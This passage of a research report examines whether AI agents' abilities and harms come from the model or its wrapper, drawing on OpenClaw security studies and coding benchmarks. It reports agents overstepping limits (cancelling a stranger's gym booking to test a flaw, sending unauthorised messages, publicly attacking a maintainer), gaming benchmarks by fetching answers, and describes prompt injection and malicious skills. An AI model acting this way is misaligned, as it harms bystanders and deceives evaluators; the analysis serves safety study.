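*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) covers 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security, which contained 521 instances of known types of software weakness. About 35% involved access, such as connections without a proper login or overly broad permissions. One user who had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram complained that it had started sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another 18% involved exposure of private data. One post described more than 900 installations open to the internet and leaking chats and passwords for other services.

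An agent can expose a password without any attack. In one case that Akhond and colleagues reconstructed, a user asks OpenClaw to find a fault in a project. The agent reads the project's settings, a sensible place to look, and the settings contain a password. OpenClaw then sends the password to the model, which may repeat it in the reply. A cautious model might leave it out, but keeping the password where the agent could not read it would have been safer.

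Some harm came from skills, which are add-ons written by other people. Li and colleagues report that Koi Security checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 of them malicious, about 12%. The known total later rose to 1,184. Installing a malicious skill is much like installing any other malicious program, except that the skill may gain access to everything the agent can reach. A strong, well-behaved model would offer little protection if the skill's own code stole the data.

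*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) classifies insecure connections, exposed passwords and excessive privileges as "deployment and runtime security problems", separate from failures of the model. It adds that these problems are more serious in an agent, because the agent can immediately act on whatever access it receives.

Prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions in an email, web page or document as if they came from its owner, is harder to assign to one component. Injection of various kinds made up about 17% of the weaknesses that Akhond and colleagues counted. A language model receives its owner's request and the text of a web page in the same stream, and sometimes follows the page instead of the request. That is a fault in the model, but in a chatbot with no tools it usually produces only an odd answer. Li and colleagues describe three conditions that together make it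 dangerous: the agent can see private data, it reads text from strangers, and it can send things out. Removing any one of them prevents the worst leaks, even if the model follows injected instructions just as often.

Zechner doubts that this is practical. An agent without network access is safe from leaking data but, in his view, mostly useless. Once an agent can write and run code, he regards most other protections as "security theater". Pi therefore never asks for permission. For anyone uncomfortable with this, he recommends running Pi in a container, a closed-off part of the computer. His argument that everybody already works without permission checks is overstated, but it fits the system administrator in the discussion of Karnofsky's post, who removed human approvals once a program had proved reliable.

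A missing limit can be expensive too. One OpenClaw agent got stuck retrying something while its owner slept and used about two million tokens in six hours. AutoGPT also got stuck in loops. Better models may make such loops rarer, but a few lines of code capping steps or spending would have limited the loss.

The percentages from Akhond and colleagues probably overstate how much of the risk comes from the wrapper. The researchers sorted the reports using a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, which suits missing logins much better than an agent's poor judgement. They did not confirm that attackers could exploit each weakness, and they counted each kind of weakness once per report, however much damage it did.

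### Harms that better permissions might not have stopped

In August 2026 an Australian man asked his OpenClaw agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, to book him a place at his gym. In a message quoted by Willison (2026), the agent reported that the booking site did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It said it had tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the top of the waiting list, which moved its user from fourth to third.

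The website's owners should have checked who was cancelling. But the agent had the access it needed for an ordinary booking, so its permissions were not obviously too wide. The harm came from how the model used them. Nobody had asked for a stranger to lose their place, and a considerate human assistant would have reported the flaw without trying it out. OpenClaw could have prevented this by asking for approval before each request to the site, but that would have made the assistant tedious to use.

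Willison (2026) also describes an agent that proposed a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the proposal. The agent, which appears to have run on OpenClaw, replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. It needed only the ability to publish. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the owner had encouraged the agent, so the case is less clear than the gym booking. Still, the two cases suggest that as agents become more capable, the model's judgement matters more, even when the owner has set reasonable permissions.

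### Who responded, and how

OpenClaw's developers never claimed it was safe. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), part of its documentation from January, called running an agent with command-line access "spicy". The developers tell users that no setup is perfectly secure and that they should start with the smallest access that works. One maintainer warned that the program was far too dangerous for anyone who did not know how to use a command line. But OpenClaw became popular in large part because people who had never programmed could use it.

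In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), security specialist Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University explained that a small mistake in permissions can grow into a serious problem, because the agent chooses when to use its skills and how to combine them. He thought the developers could fix individual flaws but not the underlying problem, since people want the program because it acts on its own. He also saw an advantage in hobbyists trying it first, because companies could learn from what went wrong.

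According to Lin, the IT departments of most organisations ban platforms like OpenClaw by default. Lin was announcing a product meant to overcome those bans and gave no figures, so "most" may be an overstatement. In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw by state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, over concerns including leaks, unauthorised deletion of data and energy use. Meanwhile, local governments in several Chinese technology centres announced measures to build an industry around it, and Tencent and other Chinese companies offered services based on it.

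These bans apply to the wrapper and its access. A bank employee who is barred from running OpenClaw on an office computer could still ask the same model a question in a chat window, if the bank allows it. The organisations could enforce the bans because they controlled their own computers, although they had no control over the models.

The companies that supply the models mostly supported OpenClaw. Anthropic's complaint in January was about the name. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, and a new foundation took over the project. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw's security risk to a virus's in February, but by May Microsoft was testing its own product based on OpenClaw. A supplier can cut off a user who breaks its rules, but OpenClaw users can switch to another supplier or to a model on their own machine.

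Other companies tried to restrict the agent from outside. NVIDIA's *How Do I Make Sure My Claw or Long‑Running Agent Is Secure* (2026) recommends a separate program that confines the agent and enforces limits on what it may do. OpenClaw users can also write rules, such as never buying anything without approval, into a file that describes the agent's personality. ClawDocs' *Core Concepts*, an unofficial guide, cautions that the model "usually follows" such instructions, so enforcement outside the model still matters. A separate approval setting can block a purchase.

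OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026, and TechSpot described it as the largest update since the program's launch. OpenClaw's announcement credited 933 contributors and listed security among the many areas they had changed, but the work had begun as an effort to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app. The sandbox, a closed-off environment for running untrusted code, was still off by default, and the program did not encrypt the passwords it stored. A new feature let several people share a session, but without network or file-system boundaries between them. The update made it easier for inexperienced people to install an agent but did not make the standard installation much safer.

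OpenClaw Enterprise, which Lin announced on 29 September, is a more serious attempt. It is designed to provide hard boundaries between trusted and untrusted work, sandboxing, detailed permissions and records of what agents do. It also uses language models to review actions, so part of its protection still depends on a predictor. The project began at OpenAI, and companies including OpenAI and Red Hat are trying it internally. It has not reached version 1.0, and Lin recommends it only for internal pilot projects, so its protections have had little testing against determined attackers.

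The advice that Akhond and colleagues collected from Reddit was also about the wrapper and its surroundings. Of 543 suggestions, 27% were about restricting access, 17% about isolating the agent, 14% about monitoring it and only 10% about human approval. This may simply reflect what users can change, since someone who runs OpenClaw can remove its access to their email in a minute but can't retrain Claude.

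### What changed between 2023 and 2026

| | AutoGPT in 2023 | OpenClaw in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual models | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and others, about three years newer |
| Help with planning | Five sub-goals and a set format for plans and criticism | Very little in Pi, the core loop |
| Access | Web search, files, running code | Full command line, plus whatever accounts the user connects |
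| Human approval | Before each further action, unless turned off | None in Pi; OpenClaw has settings for it |
| Common complaints | Unfinished tasks, repetition, invented facts | Exposed data, unwanted actions, high bills |

The main evidence that capability comes mostly from the predictor is that the core loop became simpler while the agents became much more useful. AutoGPT told the model to set sub-goals, write a plan and criticise it at every step. Pi does none of this, and Zechner leaves out even a to-do list because he finds that such lists confuse models more often than they help. If capability came mainly from clever wrappers, Pi should have been less capable than AutoGPT. The household games are further evidence, since GPT-4 won six times as many as GPT-3.5 in the same loop.

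However, "predictor" here means the whole language model, and the newer models are not just better at predicting text. Zechner says a short prompt is enough because developers had already trained the leading models heavily by reward, so that the models "inherently understand what a coding agent is". Their training had also included tools much like Pi's. In Zhu's equation, this kind of training improves $\pi$, which maps a situation and a goal directly to an action, as well as the part that predicts consequences. The newer models could therefore do some of the planning that AutoGPT tried to add from outside. The comparison supports the view that the model matters most for capability, but it does not show that an equally strong pure predictor would do as well in Pi's loop.

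Several other things also changed. Newer models can read far longer prompts, so agents depend less on summaries. OpenClaw's users gave it more access, which explains some of what it achieved and much of what went wrong. The public record is also skewed, because people share the most impressive and most alarming stories. A cleaner test would be to run AutoGPT's original code with a 2026 model, and OpenClaw with the original GPT-4.

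Capability and access also made each other more dangerous. AutoGPT could run code and browse the web in 2023, but an agent that loses track of its task after a few steps seldom gets far enough to misuse its access. The same access becomes risky once the model can carry out a long task, so a user who upgrades the model in an old wrapper increases the risk without changing any permissions.

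## Coding benchmarks that change the model and the wrapper separately

To find out how much of an agent's ability comes from its model, researchers can keep the wrapper the same and change the model, or the reverse. They have mostly done this with coding agents, because software can grade programming tasks. Giving a model its first wrapper makes a large difference. After that, replacing a competent wrapper with a more elaborate one usually changes the score by only a few percentage points, while a much stronger model adds far more. There are exceptions. In one case, a different wrapper nearly doubled a model's score a week after testers had published the lower figure, so a safety test that uses only one wrapper may underestimate what a model can do.

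### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, consists of problems that people reported on GitHub with 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and a copy of the project's code, and has to produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark applies the patch and runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. The agent solves the task if all the tests pass, and its score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

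The full SWE-bench benchmark has 2,294 tasks. Its website also offers Lite, a set of 300 tasks that is cheaper to run, and Verified, a set of 500 from which people have removed faulty tasks. Terminal-Bench works in much the same way, with tasks that an agent carries out from a command line, such as compiling software.

Every entry on these leaderboards combines a model with a wrapper, and one score per entry can't show how much each part contributed.

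### How to divide the credit

Suppose researchers test a weak and a strong model, each in a simple and an elaborate wrapper, and get these invented results:

| | Simple wrapper | Elaborate wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 5% | 10% |
| Strong model | 60% | 75% |

Upgrading both the model and the wrapper raises the score from 5% to 75%. Upgrading the wrapper first adds 5 points, and upgrading the model then adds 65. In the other order, the model adds 55 points and the wrapper adds 15. Each part's contribution therefore depends on the order, and there is no reason to prefer either one. A common solution is to average over both orders, which gives what game theorists call the Shapley value. This credits the model with 60 of the 70 points and the wrapper with 10.

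The elaborate wrapper roughly doubles the odds of success for both models, from 1:19 to 1:9 for the weak model and from 3:2 to 3:1 for the strong one. Measured in percentage points, the strong model gains three times as much, 15 points against 5.

The split also depends on which models the researchers choose. If the "weak" model had been almost as good as the strong one, the wrapper would have accounted for most of the difference in scores. Any claim that the model matters more than the wrapper therefore applies only to a particular range of models and wrappers.

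### From no wrapper to a first wrapper

Before there were many such experiments, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put improvements of this kind on a common scale. They defined the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement as

$$\text{gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation that went into training the model, and $C'$ is the amount it would take to train an unimproved model that performs equally well. If a model with a web browser does as well as a model with five times the training and no browser, the browser's gain is 5.

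Davidson and colleagues estimated from other people's published results that most of the improvements they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some above 20. For agents, they estimated a gain of more than 10, based on one system's results on short programming problems. That system also took about 80 times as much computation to run. When an improvement required further training, this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They estimated that the computation for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, which means many people could afford to improve such a model but not to train one.

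They cautioned that a gain of 5 on one benchmark is worth less than five times the training, because more training helps with nearly everything. They also didn't know how the gains would change as models got stronger.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested one model, GPT-4 Turbo, on SWE-bench Lite in three set-ups. In the simplest, a search program picked out relevant files and the model wrote a patch in one go. It solved 2.67% of the tasks. When it worked in a loop with an ordinary command line, it solved 11%. With SWE-agent, a wrapper with special commands for searching, viewing and editing files, it solved 18%.

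The design of these commands affected the score. Without the editing command, it fell to 10.3%. One version of the search tool showed results one at a time, and the model often paged through every match until it used up its budget or context window. It solved 12% with that tool, compared with 15.7% with no search tool.

Yang and colleagues also tested Claude 3 Opus, which solved 4.33% of the Lite tasks without a loop and 13% in SWE-agent. Changing the set-up added 15 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 9 for Claude 3 Opus. Changing the model made less difference. Claude was slightly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo without a loop and 5 points behind it in SWE-agent.

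This is the clearest case in which the wrapper mattered more than the model. But the two models were close in ability, and more than half of GPT-4 Turbo's gain came simply from putting it in a loop with a command line. Davidson and colleagues similarly based their estimate for agents on a comparison between an agent and a model that was just given a few examples in its prompt. Neither result measures how much a sophisticated wrapper improves on a basic one when the model is strong.

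### A hundred lines against commercial products

In July 2025 the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and almost nothing else. Its documentation, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, describes the agent as about 100 lines of Python, plus a little more code to connect it to a model and a computer. The agent scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified at its release and later reached 74% with Gemini 3 Pro. These scores aren't directly comparable with SWE-agent's 18% on the Lite set, which has different tasks, but the difference in tasks is unlikely to explain such a large improvement. Better models had made most of the special commands unnecessary, much as OpenClaw's core loop needed less help with planning than AutoGPT's. The benchmark's website now shows every model's score with mini-SWE-agent by default, so the default results compare models.

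Commercial wrappers are much larger. *HARBOR* (2026) cites an audit of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which estimated that about 98.4% of its code handles things like permissions, long conversations and recovery from failures, and 1.6% is "AI decision logic". This shows where the engineering effort goes, but some of that code, such as permission checks, makes the agent safer to use without helping it solve more tasks.

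METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, checked whether using its own simple wrappers was making it underrate models (METR, 2026). It measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long humans take to do the tasks that the model can complete half the time. Its ReAct wrapper takes an action, reads the result and repeats. Its Triframe wrapper is closer to the textbook planner. At each step, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. The wrapper then carries out the best-rated one.

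METR compared two wrappers, Claude Code and ReAct, on Claude Opus 4.5, and two others, Triframe and OpenAI's Codex, on GPT-5. To estimate the effect of luck, it resampled its results many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

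The comparison may be a little unfair to the commercial products, because companies design them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, even though no user was present. METR also thought small changes to the prompts could make both products moderately better at working alone.

### How much of a difference is luck

An agent doesn't solve exactly the same tasks each time it runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) cite an experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. Many published gains from better wrappers are smaller than that. Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in three wrappers (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and the free program OpenCode) and repeated many of the runs unchanged.

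On the 45 hardest tasks, running the same agent again changed 13% of outcomes, from solved to unsolved or the reverse. Switching wrappers also changed 13% of outcomes, and switching models changed 26%. A given model mostly edited the same files whichever wrapper it used. On 445 easier tasks, four models each scored almost the same in Claude Code as in mini-SWE-agent, with an average difference of 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends the model about 20 times as much fixed text at every step.

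The differences between models were much larger. In mini-SWE-agent, the weakest of the seven models solved 13 to 15 of the hard tasks and the strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 37. Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code and 38 in OpenCode, so it did no better on these tasks in Claude Code, its own maker's wrapper.

A few pairings of model and wrapper did matter. On the easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two wrappers, probably because Claude Code prompted the model to continue when its answer hit the length limit and OpenCode did not. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent. So a wrapper that works poorly with one model may work well with another.

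Cost varied more than success. For one model, the most expensive wrapper cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found an even wider range on 50 command-line tasks, where one wrapper used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between the three wrappers and by 4 to 10 points between the two models. With only 50 tasks, these differences are too small to show whether the wrapper or the model mattered more.

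*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has 642 tasks and tested three open-weight models in three wrappers, mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi (the small agent at the core of OpenClaw). Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in outcomes. Differences between models explained 2.7%, nine times as much as the 0.3% explained by differences between wrappers.

Some evidence suggests that the wrapper matters more. *Position* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 20 points higher in some wrappers than in others on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. But leaderboard entries come from different teams, and some wrappers are poorly set up for the test. Liu and Han mention one that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to a benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A bad wrapper can evidently ruin a good model's results, which is compatible with the finding that scores differ little between competent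 wrappers.

### A score that nearly doubled in a week

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a project based at Princeton University. They compared wrappers designed for one benchmark with a general-purpose wrapper. The specialised wrapper did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better in one wrapper and OpenAI's models in another.

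In late 2025 the team tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench in CORE-Agent, the team's own specialised wrapper, and published a score of 42%. Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, and it scored 78%. A week after publishing the first result, the team announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that it had corrected several grading errors, which raised the Claude Code score to 95%. The table gives the uncorrected scores for all four models the team compared.

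| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 scores 9 points lower than the older Opus 4.1 when both run in CORE-Agent, so a test using only that wrapper would make the newer model look worse. Keeping Opus 4.1 and changing only the wrapper also lowers the score by 9 points, but changing both raises it by 27. The averaging method credits each component with half of that gain, which is arithmetically correct but doesn't show that neither change helped by itself. Each 9-point drop amounts to four tasks out of 45 and could be luck, but the 36-point jump for Opus 4.5 when the wrapper changes is much too large for that.

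The team didn't know the cause. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. METR's results make the second explanation more plausible, since the same Opus 4.5 did as well in the very simple ReAct as in Claude Code, although on different tasks. If so, Opus 4.5 improved mainly because it was no longer using an unsuitable wrapper. The leaderboard's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists a score of 33% with the general-purpose wrapper, so a simple or general wrapper didn't guarantee a good result.

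### Estimates from whole leaderboards

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, used a statistical model to divide the credit across hundreds of leaderboard entries. It treats an agent's chance $P$ of solving a task as

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \mu_{\text{model}} + \gamma_{\text{wrapper}} + \delta_{\text{pair}} - b_{\text{task}}$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, the scale on which the wrapper in the invented example helped both models about equally. On the right, $\mu$ is the model's ability, $\gamma$ is what the wrapper adds with any model, and $b$ is the difficulty of the task. The term $\delta$ covers effects specific to one pairing of model and wrapper, such as Opus 4.5 doing unexpectedly well in Claude Code. It also includes luck and unrecorded differences between runs.

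Across 166 entries for SWE-bench Verified, models accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, wrappers for 38% and pairings for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one wrapper, so the data could hardly separate their effects. When Bulut kept only the 35 entries in which models and wrappers overlapped, the model's share rose to 81%, with 14% for wrappers and 5% for pairings. These shares are imprecise, and the model's could be anywhere from 54% to 93%. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has much more overlap, and there models accounted for 88% (with a range of 82% to 93%), wrappers for 8% and pairings for 4%.

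Shares of variance make the wrapper look less useful than it is, because variance is based on squared differences. The Terminal-Bench estimates imply that if an agent has a 50% chance at some task, a model one standard deviation better would raise it to about 82%, and a wrapper one standard deviation better would raise it to about 62%, which is still a worthwhile gain. The estimates also come from teams that chose their own combinations, so they don't strictly show what would happen if models and wrappers were paired at random.

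### Wrappers designed by models

In 2026 several groups had AI agents write the wrappers. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent reads the code of earlier wrappers, their scores and records of what went wrong, then proposes a new version. On TerminalBench-2, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 76.4% of tasks with the resulting wrapper and 74.7% with a good hand-made one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the figures were 37.6% and 35.5%. The automatic design added about 2 points for each model, while the two models were nearly 40 points apart.

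*AGL-SKILL* (2026) gave coding agents a target agent, some practice tasks and a budget, with no guidance on how to improve the target. The coding agents beat the strongest published method for this sort of improvement on all five benchmarks. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) measures how well new models improve wrappers. If models become good at this, the design of a wrapper will depend on how good a predictor its author can use.

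A better wrapper could make an agent more reliable at tasks it could already do sometimes, or let it do tasks it never managed before. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tried to distinguish these effects by giving agents many attempts at each task. They used the Meta-Harness method to improve a small model's wrapper and compared the result with a larger model in the original wrapper.

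On a test of predicting criminal charges, the small model with the improved wrapper scored 16 points higher than the large model when each had one attempt. With 64 attempts, the small model solved 56% of the cases at least once and the large model solved 60%. The small model had already solved 53% with its original wrapper, so most of its gain came from getting the right answer more often in cases it could already solve. On the hardest questions in a test of answering from several documents, the improved wrappers barely increased the number of questions the small model could ever solve, and the larger model remained ahead.

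But wrappers sometimes made new tasks possible. One question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original wrapper searched twice for nearly the same words, and in 128 attempts it never found the page it needed. The improved wrapper used a name from the first search in the second, and with the information it fetched, the model answered correctly 122 times.

### Capability, scarcity and the source of harm

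These experiments support the view that dangerous capability lies mostly in the model, provided the agent has a reasonable wrapper and the models differ substantially in strength. "Model" here includes training beyond predicting text, as in the comparison of AutoGPT with OpenClaw.

They also suggest that a good wrapper is rarely hard to get. Anyone can download mini-SWE-agent, and on most of the tests it did about as well as large commercial products. A better wrapper did not make up for a weaker model. Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B on their own computers with three wrappers, and it solved at most 20 of the 45 hard tasks in any of them, while Opus 5.5 solved at least 36 in each. Larger open-weight models would narrow that gap, but a swindler with only a small model could not close it by writing a better wrapper.

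The CORE-Bench announcement gives one reason for doubt. A developer can train its model and wrapper to work together, and outside programmers cannot easily copy that match. If this becomes common, the scarce thing may be a well-matched model and wrapper. Opus 5.5's results in the three wrappers suggest that the advantage is inconsistent so far.

These results don't show where a harmful aim would come from, because the benchmark gives every agent the same harmless goal. The scores also leave out most harm. A patch that passes the tests counts as a success even if the agent copied someone's passwords while writing it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

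Their records of what agents did are more informative on this point. Some agents searched online for the benchmark's answers, and some booked flights with the wrong credit card. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models had web access, and in 71% of attempts the agent downloaded the project's real fix from GitHub. Liu and Han threw out those runs and cut off the network. Web access made the shortcut possible and the model used it, so we can't tell from the number of solved tasks which component was at fault.

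Researchers could investigate this by again changing the model and wrapper separately, but counting harmful actions instead of solved tasks. Part of Vats and Golev's study comes close. OpenHands-SDK submitted a plausible but wrong solution in 6 of 50 tasks with one model and 8 of 50 with the other, while the other two wrappers never did. The wrapper thus affected how agents failed even where it had little effect on the failure rate. These submissions came from errors rather than bad aims, but a confident wrong answer can do more damage than an admission of failure.

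### Testing a model before its best wrapper exists

Developers often test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it. If they test it in only one wrapper, they can underestimate those abilities, because users may later find a better wrapper. Suppose a company had planned to add protections to any model that scored above 60% on CORE-Bench. If it had tested Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, it would have released the model without them, and a week later the same model would have scored well above 60% in a better wrapper.

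That mistake would have been avoidable, because Claude Code already existed. Testers can try several wrappers, including the developer's own. They can give the model many attempts; in the test on criminal charges, 64 attempts in the original wrapper revealed most of the cases that the improved wrapper later made routine. They can also have a coding agent spend a fixed budget on improving the wrapper, which is roughly what a determined user might do after release.

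Statistical prediction is less reliable for this purpose because it can miss unusual pairings of model and wrapper, which a safety test has to catch. When Bulut predicted the score of an untested combination from other results for its model and wrapper, the error averaged 4 points on Terminal-Bench and 7 on SWE-bench. A simple prediction would have been much further off for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. The other three Claude models scored on average 7 points higher in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, which suggests a score of about 50% for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, but it scored 78%.

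To cover improvements that nobody has invented yet, Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, in which developers introduce protections at a lower level of capability than they currently consider dangerous. The size of the buffer is hard to choose, because most comparisons of competent wrappers would justify around 5 points, while CORE-Bench would justify 36. Liu and Han found some reassuring evidence that wrappers improve slowly. Claude Opus 5 did about equally well on the hard tasks in a year-old version of Claude Code, and they cite another study in which 35 successive releases of one wrapper brought no significant gain with the model held fixed.

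But Opus 5.5 already solved about 95% of the easier tasks, so even an excellent new wrapper could have raised its score there only slightly. Coding benchmarks also provide little evidence about wrappers that give a model a new kind of access, such as Davidson and colleagues' example of connecting a model to robotic equipment that synthesises chemicals. Repeated attempts in mini-SWE-agent would not show what a model could do with that equipment. Even if a rule required developers to test models with tools, they would still choose which ones.

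The consequences of a wrong guess depend on how the developer releases the model. The developer of a hosted model can retest it when a better wrapper appears and restrict access if the results are worrying, but the developer of an open-weight model has to allow for future wrappers before release.

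## Agents trained as a single network

The benchmark experiments treated the model and the wrapper as separate parts, but developers now train many models directly on agent tasks. In end-to-end reinforcement learning, one network attempts whole multi-step tasks, a program or another model scores the results, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Much of the planning then happens inside the model, where nobody can find the goal and change it by editing a line of code. Researchers disagree about what reward training adds to a model, and how much this weakens the case for predictors depends partly on the answer.

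### AlphaGo Zero's search and its network

AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's 2017 Go program, has a planner that is separate from its network. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes how the two work together. The network receives a board position and outputs a probability $p$ for each possible move and an estimate $v$ of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The rules of Go determine exactly what the board will look like after any move, so the network doesn't need to predict it.

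To choose a move, the search explores possible continuations of the game. During training it explored 1,600 per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $s$ is the position and $a$ the move. $Q$ is the average of the network's estimates for the positions that the search has reached through that move, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, and $N$ counts how often the search has tried it. The search therefore begins with moves that the network rates as likely, spends less time on them if they turn out badly, and gradually tries others. At the end, the program picks a move, favouring the ones that the search tried most.

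These moves are usually much stronger than the ones the network would pick by itself, and the training method exploits that difference. The program plays against itself, and training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ records who won the game and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ holds the search's probabilities for each move. The first term trains the network to predict the winner, the second trains it to match these probabilities, and the third keeps the parameters small. The program then combines the updated network with the search again (Google DeepMind, 2017). A better network makes the search stronger, so the network has better move probabilities to imitate in the next round.

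AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and rated it on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network and search | 5,185 |
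| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals online in 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

The network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search, according to the standard Elo formula. The formula is unreliable for such a wide gap, but the planner clearly added a great deal of playing strength. Training had also moved a good deal of planning into the network. The network alone looks no moves ahead, yet by the ratings in the bottom two rows it should win about 37% of its games against AlphaGo Fan, which had its own search and ran on 176 graphics chips.

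The network's $p$ is still a prediction, but it predicts the program's own best move. A program that simply plays the most probable move is an agent without a search. Its goal is also harder to change than the full system's. To make the full system pursue a different goal, such as capturing as many stones as possible, a programmer could start by changing how the search scores positions. The network alone has no such score to edit, and its tendency to favor winning moves is spread across its parameters, so changing the goal would take new training.

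### Predicting a text and earning a reward

Developers first train a language model to predict text. For a text of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$ (words or parts of words), training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The text is fixed, so the model's output doesn't affect which word comes next. The model does best by giving each possible word its true probability of coming next.

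For reinforcement learning, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the objective as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[\,r\,]\right]$$

where $x$ is a task from a collection $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a whole sequence that the model produces, and $r$ is its reward, for example 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The model now writes its own training data. A token becomes more likely if the sequences containing it tend to score well, even if hardly any person would have written it.

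Suppose people answering a certain kind of question look up the answer 30% of the time and rely on memory 70% of the time. Looking it up gives the right answer in 90% of cases, and memory in 40%. A model trained to predict these people learns the 30/70 split. If it answers by sampling from its predictions, it will be right $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 55\%$ of the time. Rewarding correct answers pushes the model towards always looking up the answer, which would raise its accuracy to 90%.

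The trained model then gives "look it up" a probability near 100%, which is badly wrong as a forecast of what people do, because the number is now a preference rather than an estimate. If the model happens to try inventing a source, and the grader accepts invented sources 95% of the time, training will favour inventing sources instead.

Silver and colleagues trained a second network, of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves of human Go experts. The second network predicted these moves more accurately, but AlphaGo Zero, which had learned by playing against itself, defeated it within the first day of training.

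### Two research agents from 2025

OpenAI's deep research and Moonshot AI's Kimi-Researcher both search the web for many minutes and then write a report. People usually build agents by drawing up a graph of steps and having a language model make the decisions at some of them. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, Josh Tobin, one of the leads of deep research, said that agents he had built this way at a start-up broke down in real use, because nobody could anticipate every situation and the models had never been trained to make those particular decisions. Deep research, by contrast, is "all driven by the model itself," said his colleague Isa Fulford.

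Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a loop much like OpenClaw's, with three tools, for searching, browsing and running code. The model chooses what to do next, and the wrapper manages memory and access. The wrapper drops documents that are no longer needed, because otherwise the text could outgrow the model's limit within ten steps. An average task takes 23 reasoning steps and covers more than 200 web addresses.

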